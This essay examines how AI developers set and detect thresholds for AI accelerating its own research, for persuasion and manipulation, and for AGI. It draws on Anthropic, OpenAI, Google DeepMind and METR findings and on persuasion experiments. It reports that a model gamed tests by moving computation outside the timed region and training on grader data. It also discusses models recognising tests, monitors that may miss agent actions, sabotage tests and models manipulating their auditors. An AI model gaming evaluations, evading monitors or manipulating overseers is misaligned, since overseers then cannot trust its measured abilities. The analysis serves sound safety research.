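These measures are meant to be combined. If a company's AI systems gained more say in major decisions while their work contained more defects, that would be more concerning than either change alone. Combining measures also helps identify false alarms. If a company spends $600 million on research staff and $1.4 billion on computing, the computing share is 70%. A 50% rise in chip prices would raise that share to about 78% with no extra automation, but records of researchers' time would show that their work had not changed.

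Some of this information is commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for measures such as spending shares and attempts by AI systems to subvert research, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Outside groups could estimate headcounts and the use of computing power from public sources.

Anthropic has already adopted part of this approach. It plans to publish its automation index regularly, along with measures of how it oversees its agents and divides its computing power. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development. In August, an automatic monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. That low rate could mean the agents rarely tried anything dangerous, or that the monitor missed most of what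 they tried. Another of the 14 measures would help distinguish between these explanations. A company would instruct a model to sabotage research in a realistic test environment and count how often its monitors caught the sabotage.

Figures from different companies will be hard to compare as long as each company draws up its own list of tasks. Epoch AI has proposed a shared list modelled on O*NET, the US government's database of what people do in each occupation. This would let developers report on the same parts of the research process. Epoch AI acknowledges that somebody would still have to measure how well AI does each task.

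Even with better data, a company would still have to decide how to respond. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level at which its published metrics would trigger limits. The think tank IFP wants policymakers to identify which automated research activities are dangerous, set thresholds for them, and create incentives for companies that exceed the thresholds to move resources elsewhere. It leaves the levels to later analysis. *Comprehension Audits* also points out that none of the companies' metrics measures whether staff still understand what they are building.

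## Would a crossing be noticed before it happened?

A company that relies on measuring its pace of progress would probably not notice a crossing before it happened. Telling a doubled pace from a run of good releases takes many months of data, and the faster progress continues in the meantime. Tests of individual models could give an earlier warning, but the best models now pass most of them. In September 2026 Anthropic reported no sustained doubling due to AI, and seven weeks later it declared its threshold met.

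### The delay built into a lagging indicator

OpenAI's lagging indicator for Critical self-improvement requires progress at five times the 2024 pace for "several months". If that means six months, a company will have made as much progress as 30 months at the 2024 pace before a model meets the condition. If it means three months, the equivalent is 15 months. At OpenAI's example of four weeks per generation, six months is enough for six new generations of models, each as large a step as the one from o1 to o3.

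These calculations assume that the pace of progress jumps to five times normal overnight. If it climbed steadily from one to five times normal over a year, the company would make about three years of progress during the climb, and five and a half years in total by the end of the six months.

OpenAI also has a leading indicator for the Critical level, "a superhuman research-scientist agent", but *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that this indicator comes too late to act on, because the model would already outperform the best researchers. It suggests that OpenAI halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, about the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading conference. Two months is roughly 350 working hours, over 20 times the longest horizon METR considers reliable, so someone would first have to build a test that can measure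 horizons that long.

Anthropic's delay should be shorter, because its multiple is two and it can count acceleration that it only expects. But when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview, it identified another source of delay. Anthropic pointed out that people and older models produce the progress that leads to a new model. The new model's own effect on research appears only in its successors, so no test at release can observe that effect.

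### How small the signal is at first

Suppose a capability index normally rises 15 points a year, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for the best models. If the pace doubles, the index will rise 7.5 points in the next three months instead of 3.75, a difference of less than 4 points. A company that releases a leading model every three months gains about that much from each ordinary release, so the first three months at double the pace could look like one release arriving early.

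The measurement error is larger than this. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which includes many internal benchmarks, Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1, with a 95% confidence interval from 158.0 to 167.3. If two models have independent errors of about that size, the gap between their scores must differ from the expected gap by about 6.6 points to stand out. A doubled pace takes just over five months to produce that difference. If research also takes four months to reach a finished model, the doubling becomes visible after about nine months, when the company has made as much progress as it would normally make in a year and a half.

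A trend line through many models is more precise than a comparison of two, but Anthropic counts only models that advance its own frontier, which leaves few points. It fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. For Mythos Preview, the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of the three previous models marked the break between the two lines.

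A single strong release can look like a change of pace. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on Mythos Preview, argues that Anthropic appeared to have made half a year's normal progress in two months, and asks whether this was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend. One more model would not have been enough to tell with confidence. The Indian Express reports that METR, with a year of data, estimated in November that Anthropic's scores had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval rules out an unchanged pace, but the true rate could still be well short of double. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

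Anthropic treats the index as a way to rule out acceleration, reasoning that if general capabilities are not accelerating, AI cannot be accelerating them. This works only if there is enough data to reveal an acceleration. In the first few months, a company would probably see a steady line whether or not an acceleration had begun.

### What weakens the earlier tests

Tests of research skill ought to give a warning before the pace changes, but they have lost most of their value through saturation. Claude Opus 4.5 had "just barely" reached the scores that Anthropic set as the limit for easily ruling out a crossing. In one test, a model has to speed up a small program that runs on AI chips. Anthropic equated a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of expert work, and Mythos Preview managed 399-fold. Opus 5 fell short of the top human mark on only two tests in the suite, and the older Mythos 5 had passed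 that mark on one of them, a forecasting task. The results no longer rank recent models reliably. Saturation also makes the index less precise, because most of its benchmarks are now too easy for the best models.

Elicitation can greatly change a model's score, so results obtained with limited elicitation or time are lower bounds on what the model can do. On the same chip-program test, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with Anthropic's standard scaffold and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental one. The first score is below the mark for eight hours of expert work, and the second is well above the mark for 40 hours. Outside testers gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem but had too little time to run many experiments. The model found four of the five key insights, against two for Opus 4.6, and missed the last one partly because of the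 time limit.

Cheating inflates scores. In one test Mythos Preview moved the computation outside the part of the program that was being timed, and in another it trained on the grader's own test data. Anthropic found these attempts and excluded them. The company also relies on models to run its tests. Under time pressure, it used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for the model's own evaluation and to analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledged that this could let a misaligned model influence the measurement of its abilities, but did not think the risk was significant with Opus 4.6.

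Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic observed "elevated levels" of test recognition in Opus 5, though lower than in some other recent models, but its risk assessment gives no percentage. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing this recognition in that earlier model modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour. For Opus 5, Anthropic built its audits from real code and real work sessions to make them harder to recognise, and thought it unlikely that recognition had undermined its conclusions. Its monitoring found no case of deliberate underperformance. However, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that recognition may be more common than the company believes.

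This is a bigger problem for judging whether a model would commit sabotage than for judging how much it speeds up research. If a model did badly in tests but well in daily research, the researchers using it would soon become suspicious, and if it did badly in both, it would not speed up research much.

The last weakness is that developers publish system cards, their reports on a model's abilities and risks, when they release the model, but the models that do most for their research may be unreleased. METR found that the acceleration at Anthropic came from three such models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that their training runs finished between July and October. Anthropic's August risk report did cover Model 2.

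People who could see only the released models had less reason to suspect an acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that the public scores fit a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by the usual pace. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). thezvi notes that even METR's team did not anticipate a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

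### Anthropic's record

| Model | Anthropic's finding | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Cannot replace a junior researcher, but ruling this out is getting harder | Outside experts consulted on the results |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | The same, on more subjective evidence | METR agreed that risk was low but found the argument inadequate |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Progress has sped up, but not because of AI | METR and Epoch AI tested the model |
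| Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Well below human engineers, on the expected trend | METR's testing was "consistent" |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | No sustained doubling due to AI | None cited for AI research |
| Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | No sustained doubling due to AI | Unnamed external testing was "consistent" |
| Threshold declared met (November 2026) | Met, on overall progress and expected models | METR's 11-week investigation |

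For Opus 4.5, Anthropic reasoned that the model would lose its way over several weeks of work and could not investigate, communicate and collaborate as a junior researcher does. It thought that models with much better scaffolding might not be far from the threshold. For Opus 4.6, it changed this wording to "may be close", and some of the staff it surveyed thought the model could already reach the threshold with powerful enough tools. An independent team inside the company reviewed both assessments, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made the decisions. thezvi agreed with the release of Opus 4.6 but thought the process was "breaking down" and could not be trusted to get the right answer for Opus 5.

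Mythos Preview was the first hard case under the new threshold because its scores were above the previous trend. Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking AI had not doubled the pace of progress. The main one was that the gains it could identify came from human research. It had interviewed the people responsible, who had made their advances without significant help from the models of the time. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence and also the evidence it could least support in public, although it gave external reviewers more detail.

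The second reason was the delay described above, in which a model's score reflects the work of its predecessors. This delay makes the high score weaker evidence that Mythos Preview had crossed the threshold, but it isn't evidence that the model hadn't. The other two reasons were that the productivity gains staff reported were too small to double progress, and that the model's major contributions claimed early on proved smaller when Anthropic investigated them. Anthropic acknowledged that it had investigated only the positive claims.

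These are fairly good reasons to believe that AI had not caused the jump, if the interviews were accurate, but weaker reasons for confidence about the following months. Anthropic also argued that an AI system could dramatically accelerate research only by replacing many senior researchers or by having extreme abilities in a few core areas, and that staff would notice either one. METR later found that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people who still had their jobs, which fits neither description.

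With Opus 5, Anthropic again relied mostly on daily use. The model's score was statistically indistinguishable from that of Mythos 5, so Anthropic saw no sign of further acceleration. It added that the model helped mainly with engineering rather than research judgement, and that staff had not taken it up in a way that suggested a leap in ability. The score comparison is weak evidence because the confidence intervals are so wide. Take-up is more useful because it does not depend on benchmarks and the company can measure it within weeks.

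In its published August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unredacted version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, which read the unredacted version, calculated that one of the leading indicators in it implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

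A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 described the model as "far from substituting" for the company's researchers and again reported no sustained doubling due to AI. METR's investigators, who had been at work in the company since 12 August, reported on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, Infobae reports. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who was not on the team, read the report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the threshold for dramatic acceleration looked "already" crossed.

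Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The securities filing that declared the threshold met followed on 10 November.

METR's numbers don't show whether the September finding was wrong. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the earlier one, so AI has made progress only about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Anthropic's policy requires both double the rate without AI and double the fastest past rate, so progress was still some way below the threshold in October, unless the company counted the acceleration it expected from its next models, as the policy allows and as it did in the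 filing. METR also warned that its estimate could be too high, because the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check and because the pace before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

The earlier findings are easier to defend. METR thinks other factors probably mattered more than AI in late 2025, which is consistent with what Anthropic wrote about Mythos Preview. The record's weakness is that Anthropic's public answer remained a firm "no" while its private estimate approached the threshold. Outsiders learned how close the estimate was only when METR published.

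### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's findings on self-improvement have had less outside scrutiny, and *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* found none for GPT-5.5. METR judged a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to be below the Critical level, but it relied partly on test scores from OpenAI.

OpenAI's August announcement about Astra deals with cybersecurity and contains no finding on self-improvement. In September the company claimed to have an automated research intern. Its High level compares a model's effect on the whole research staff with that of giving every researcher a mid-career engineer. An intern is junior to a mid-career engineer, but the company can run thousands of copies of it, which together could have as much effect.

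Google DeepMind would have to decide what counts as "substantially" faster before it could report a crossing of its acceleration level. Its 2025 tests of stealth and situational awareness do not measure the speed of research.

### Acting on "cannot rule out"

OpenAI handled the cyber risk from Astra differently. Its evaluations over a few days in August showed large gains in coding and hacking. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level and announced this the next day. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began to monitor all its use as an agent, including in training. OpenAI did not conclude that Astra had reached the threshold until 25 days later, when these controls were already in place.

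In August, at least ten weeks before the filing, Anthropic privately considered it plausible that the pace had more than doubled. If it had applied the same standard to its research threshold, it would have had to act then. A stricter version of the rule might have applied in April, since the range of 1.86 to 4.3 for Mythos Preview included many values above two. That would probably have been a false alarm if people made the advances behind the jump. A company that acts whenever it cannot exclude a doubling will sometimes slow down unnecessarily, and may do so at every release as the tests lose their value.

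Anthropic has taken some precautions without waiting for a determination, such as its sabotage reports. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company has also moved the start of its next large training run from November to January to strengthen its safeguards, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the decision as precautionary and not a response to any incident.

The cyber case was easier because OpenAI could test Astra's hacking in days, whereas a change in the pace of research takes months to measure. OpenAI also had a particular model to isolate. But when research speeds up because hundreds of people work with thousands of agents, a company that wants to act early has to restrict how its own staff do their jobs.

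## Can a threshold be set for persuasion and manipulation?

Persuasion is quicker to test than the pace of AI research. An experimenter can ask people what they think, have them talk to a model for 15 minutes, and ask again. Experiments like this show that AI can now out-persuade expert humans in text conversations. Deciding which result should count as dangerous is harder, because the harm also depends on how many people the model reaches, how long its influence lasts and who is arguing for the other side.

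### OpenAI's four levels

In 2023, OpenAI graded persuasion by comparing what a model could write with what people already produce.

| Level | Persuasive effect | What OpenAI feared |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Very little, since such articles are common |
| Medium | Like an op-ed in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with a typical person | Cheap help for biased journalism, voter drives and ordinary scams |
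| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | Enough to make almost anyone act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | Control of states, theft of secrets, interference with democracy |

A company could test for the Medium level by comparing a model with randomly chosen people. The High level is much vaguer because OpenAI didn't explain who counts as a country-wide change agent, and such a person's influence presumably comes from fame and allies as well as skill with words. The two levels are also far apart, since a champion debater is more persuasive than a typical person but does not change a whole country. This gap mattered because OpenAI's rules let it release a model at Medium but not at High.

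The Critical level would be hard to test, because a direct experiment would require getting people to act against their own interests.

### Why OpenAI dropped the category

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, without keeping it even as a research category. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company would stop assessing models for this risk before release. OpenAI planned to rely instead on its rules for model behavior, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

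OpenAI's two main reasons were that persuasion did not fit its five criteria for severe risks and that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". As examples, it mentioned its work on an industry standard for showing where content comes from and its support for state laws on the same subject.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that society has to deal with some persuasion risks, but doubts that it could cope with a model able to convince almost anyone. The only criterion he could find that would exclude persuasion was the one requiring harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy. He objects that people might be unable to reverse the harm because the model had persuaded them not to. A model at the Critical level could also persuade people that it was not at that level.

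That last worry applies less to a controlled experiment, which measures changes in participants' recorded opinions rather than relying on the testers' impression of the model. But the people who decide how to respond to the result could still be open to persuasion. The objection about remedies is also partly right, even if opinions soon revert. If a campaign misleads voters during the week of an election, the election result will stand after they change their minds back.

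Goldman and Kahn also quote Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, who said the decision ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children, to people who know little about AI, or under an authoritarian government. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously defended OpenAI because he thought persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and more amorphous than a weapons or hacking risk. Later experiments have weakened his first point by showing that researchers can measure a model's persuasiveness quite precisely, but his second point has held up better.

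### Google's threshold and the EU's category

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies it to a model that can use its conversations with people to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". These changes must also reasonably result in "additional expected harm at severe scale", where "additional" means compared with a world without generative AI.

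A model could therefore change many people's minds and still fall below Google's threshold if severe harm would not reasonably follow. Google does not quantify "substantially", and it calls the threshold exploratory.

Once a model reaches the level, Google requires a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) before releasing the model outside the company. Google recommends the same protection for the model's weights as it does at its biological and cyber thresholds. It argues against more expensive security because manipulation causes harm fairly slowly and society can defend itself. OpenAI used similar reasoning to leave the risk out of its framework, whereas Google used it to decide how strong the safeguards should be.

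Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an experiment the company ran with 610 people in the UK. Some talked to a model that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments on one side of the issue. The model changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did on most measures, but Gemini 3 Pro had no significant advantage over its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

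Google determined that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold or come near the alert level, a lower mark meant to give early warning. Google did not publish a number for the alert level, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came.

The EU Code of Practice has a separate category for harmful manipulation, which covers strategically distorting what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers believe or do. Some members of the European Parliament had complained that a draft made testing for such risks voluntary. In the final version, manipulation is one of four risks that always need capability tiers, but each provider still decides what level of risk is acceptable.

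*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code defines manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. This makes manipulation hard to test for before release, because researchers may not seriously harm participants. They have to measure something milder, such as a changed opinion or a small donation, and infer the more serious harms from that.

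### AI against human persuaders

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, a large study from 2025, examined what makes a model persuasive. Its main finding, as Akbulut and colleagues summarise it, was that the factual richness of the model's answers mattered more than the model's size or tailoring the message to the listener.

Some of the same researchers then compared AI with skilled people in four experiments, with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI model. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political.

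| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused, against control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

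The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations, but they still lost. When the researchers estimated each debater's effect separately, none was above the AI average.

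Most of the AI models' advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much they write. The models wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters. Under these limits, the models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

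A capability threshold is hard to set because the same model can be much more persuasive than experts or only about as persuasive, depending on how fast it is allowed to write. As a safeguard, a company could make a model less persuasive by having it write more slowly and briefly in political conversations, though users who wanted a thorough answer would get a worse one.

The quantity of claims mattered more than their accuracy. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants mostly could not tell when their partner had made things up. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

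The study tested only text conversations between strangers. Canvassers may do better in person, and people may trust a friend or a doctor more than any stranger. The experimenters also disabled copying and pasting, which kept AI-written text out of the human replies but stopped experts from pasting in prepared material, which they might use in a real campaign.

### Do the effects last, and do people act on them?

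In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, a median of ten months after the conversations about policy. Among the 2,782 who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

A small effect that lasts for months after one short conversation is still notable. Its persistence makes it unlikely that participants were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But such a small effect also counts against the idea that a model can permanently control what people think, at least after a single conversation. Many people talk to the same AI system every day, and these experiments did not test whether repeated conversations maintain or increase the effect.

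To test effects on behaviour, the researchers ran a fourth experiment on donations to Save the Children. Participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the model raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect.

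A pound is a low stake, and success in changing one kind of behaviour may not carry over to another. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier studies, some of them their own, in which AI's effects on people's attitudes could be unrelated to its effects on their actions. Conversations full of information were also less effective in this earlier work at getting people to take political action. A company that tested only opinions could therefore misjudge a model's ability to make people vote, protest or pay.

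### Measuring manipulation instead of persuasion

Being persuaded by good evidence is often beneficial. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as persuasion that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. A threshold for persuasion alone would not distinguish a model that talks people out of false beliefs from one that talks people into them.

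Another approach is to count manipulative techniques. Akbulut and colleagues tried both approaches in nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. One group read one-sided flashcards, and two groups talked to a model with a hidden goal. For one of these two groups, the researchers explicitly told the model to use manipulative techniques. For the other, they gave no such instruction and told it not to deceive.

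In the policy conversations, the model used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8% when not. The share of people who changed their beliefs or acted on them did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, and attacks on other groups with more. The researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested, so some may be due to chance, but the correlations give little support for using the frequency of manipulative techniques to predict a model's influence.

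Automated tests also do not show whether anyone would believe the model. *CogManip* (2026) used an AI judge to score 13 models for 15 manipulative strategies across 1,000 scenarios. Four of the five models with the highest general ability scores were also the four most manipulative, which may be an early sign that the tendency grows with ability. The exception was GPT-5.4, so a developer's training choices probably matter too. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models were less willing than earlier ones to argue for harmful positions, while newer Gemini models were more willing. These results are still useful for deciding how to train a model.

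Measured outcomes also depend on the comparison group. Hackenburg's control group talked about something unrelated, so the experiment captured the whole effect of a persuasive conversation. Google's control group read flashcards that were themselves persuasive. In the health study, people who read the cards were more likely to become surer of their view than people who talked to a model that had not been instructed to manipulate them. A threshold of ten points, for example, would therefore mean quite different things in the two designs.

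Results also varied by subject and country. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health. On policy, it made people more likely to sign a petition than the flashcards did, but not significantly more likely to donate. Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A company that found low risk when it tested a model on British politics could not safely assume that the risk was also low for health advice in India.

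### From one conversation to a large harm

Even a perfect measure of a model's effect on one person would leave out most of what determines the harm. Suppose a campaign uses AI to reach one million people. The conversations bring 3 in every 100 of them over to its side, and a third of those changes last until the vote. The campaign has then changed this many minds:

1,000,000 × 0.03 × 1/3 = 10,000

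The assumption that 3% of people switch sides does not come from the 13-point shift in the experiments. That shift is an average on a scale of agreement, and many small movements can produce it without anyone switching sides. The experimenters also paid people to talk for about 14 minutes, and a campaign would struggle to hold the attention of a million strangers for that long.

The share of changes that last until the vote depends on when the conversations take place. If they take place several months before and only 14% of the changes last, as in the follow-up, the campaign ends up with 4,200 changed minds. If they take place the day before, almost all the changes will remain, and the total is close to 30,000.

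A system's reach can easily matter more than its persuasiveness. If a third of the people convinced stay convinced, a system that convinces 13 in every 100 people but reaches only 100,000 lastingly changes about 4,300 minds. A much weaker system that convinces 1 in every 100 but reaches 50 million changes about 167,000. A threshold based on effect size would cover only the first system, even though the second changes nearly 40 times as many minds. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that exposure to digital content varies far more than its persuasiveness does.

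Opponents can also win people back. If a rival campaign uses an equally good model and wins back half of the 10,000, the net effect is 5,000. If both sides are equally matched, the net effect may be close to zero, although the model's developer could still favor one side by choosing which positions the model will argue for.

Finally, how much it matters that 10,000 people change their minds depends on what they are deciding. They could settle a close local election but would rarely change the result of a national one, and some of them would not vote. A developer testing a model before release can estimate its effect on an individual, but will know little about how many people it will reach, when it will reach them, what opposition it will face or how close a future contest will be.

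### Which yardsticks has AI passed?

If the threshold is the persuasiveness of a typical human, AI has clearly passed it in text, where it moved opinion almost three times as far as randomly chosen people did. This would be enough for Medium on OpenAI's 2023 scale.

The evidence suggests that AI has also become more persuasive than **an expert human**, again in text and with strangers. This is the clearest yardstick because a company can recruit experts, pay them to win and publish the result. But it is a poor trigger for strict safeguards. AI passed it mostly by supplying more information faster, which every developer wants its models to do, and being more persuasive than an expert doesn't automatically lead to catastrophe.

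Nobody can say whether a model has reached OpenAI's High level without first defining "country-wide change agent". The Critical level looks much further off. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of human persuaders. That is a remarkable rate, but more than half were not persuaded, and agreeing with a policy in a survey is very different from acting against one's own interests.

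**Cost per changed mind** is a closer measure of the harm, because it shows how much influence a given budget can buy. At £12 an hour, the rate the study paid its ordinary persuaders, a 14-minute conversation costs £2.80 in wages. If one conversation in a hundred produces a lasting change, each change costs £280. An AI conversation that cost 5 pence and worked equally well would reduce that to £5.

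But a campaign also has to get people's attention. If that costs £2 a person for both human and AI persuaders, the figures become £480 for humans and £205 for AI, so humans cost only a little over twice as much. AI has very probably lowered the cost of the conversation. Whether it has greatly lowered the cost of changing someone's mind depends on the price of attention, which the persuasion experiments do not measure.

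A model that misled one minister, general or bank chief could do more damage than one that swayed 10,000 voters, even though it reached far fewer people. Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that a misaligned model could influence the people who audit it. Their experiments do not show whether AI can mislead senior decision-makers or influence its auditors. Google's studies covered high-stakes subjects, but the participants were online workers who risked a bonus of a few dollars at most.

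Experts with time, colleagues and professional reasons to be suspicious may be harder to persuade than survey participants, but they may also rely on AI for much of their information. A company could test this without harming anyone by giving experienced safety reviewers a simulated release decision with a known right answer and having a model argue for the wrong one. It could then compare how often the model changed the reviewers' decisions with how often a human advocate did when given the same task.

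## Can a general milestone such as AGI serve as the trigger?

A general milestone could supplement narrower thresholds but not replace them. It can prompt caution about dangers that nobody has thought to test for. However, experts disagree about what counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability at most kinds of thinking, and a model could become dangerous well before reaching it. OpenAI has proposed using a number instead, which would avoid some of the disagreement but is even less closely tied to any particular harm.

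### Why a general trigger is appealing

Testers can measure how well a model persuades people, copies itself or speeds up research, and still miss a danger that comes from an ability they never considered. A developer could instead require strong safeguards for any model above a certain level of general ability, so that it would not have to list every route to harm. Bank regulators similarly apply stricter rules to banks above a certain size without first predicting how each one might fail.

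According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, AI Futures Project researchers Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield argue that regulating models case by case is bound to fail because neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine what dangers a model might pose in future. If they are right, passing a set of specific tests could give false reassurance.

A general milestone works as a trigger only if models reach it no later than they gain the dangerous ability, but models' abilities are uneven. Suppose a company requires its strictest safeguards once a model matches people on 80% of a broad set of tasks. A model that matched people on only 60% could be better at hacking than any human and still not trigger those safeguards.

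### Definitions of AGI

OpenAI has defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system surpassing humans in most economically valuable tasks", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI has a new scale*. Anyone applying this definition would have to decide how to count tasks, and whether the AI has to beat an average worker or the best one. In 2024 OpenAI also had an internal scale of five levels, from chatbots, through agents and systems that invent new ideas, to AI that could do the work of a whole organisation.

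*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposed grading AI systems separately on performance and generality. A "Competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Higher levels require matching the top 10% of skilled adults, then the top 1%, then outperforming everyone. A system can be far above its overall level on some tasks. The paper treats autonomy separately, as a choice about how people use a system, because the risk depends on that choice as well as on ability.

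*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard for AGI as the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses a psychological theory of human intelligence to divide ability into ten areas, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%, with almost no points for storing long-term memories.

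| Definition | Who the AI is compared with | How broad it must be |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Humans, with no level of skill stated | Most economically valuable tasks |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent" level | The median skilled adult | Most cognitive tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | All ten areas of ability |

The ten-part score is the easiest of these to check, but it shows why a definition designed to describe intelligence may be a poor safety trigger. A system with full marks in nine areas and no long-term memory would score 90%, so it would not be AGI, but it might still be excellent at hacking. A company that waited for 100% could delay safeguards until the model got better at processing sound, which has little to do with most of the dangers.

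### The clause in Microsoft's contract

The term AGI has had contractual force in at least one case. OpenAI's early agreements with Microsoft, its largest investor, gave Microsoft a licence to OpenAI's technology but excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. OpenAI could have gained commercially by declaring AGI early. With a safety threshold, a company has an incentive to delay the declaration, because it takes on extra costs once it declares the threshold reached.

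The two companies also reportedly agreed on an economic measure of AGI, a return of $100 billion (The Decoder, *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence*). An accountant could check that figure, which is an advantage in a contract, but it would be almost useless for safety. A fairly ordinary model with enough subscribers could eventually earn $100 billion, while a far more dangerous one kept for the company's own research might earn nothing.

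In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Verification would have ended OpenAI's duty to share revenue with Microsoft. It could also have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise have lasted until 2030. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would run until 2032 whether or not OpenAI reached AGI. The announcement did not define AGI or name the panel's members.

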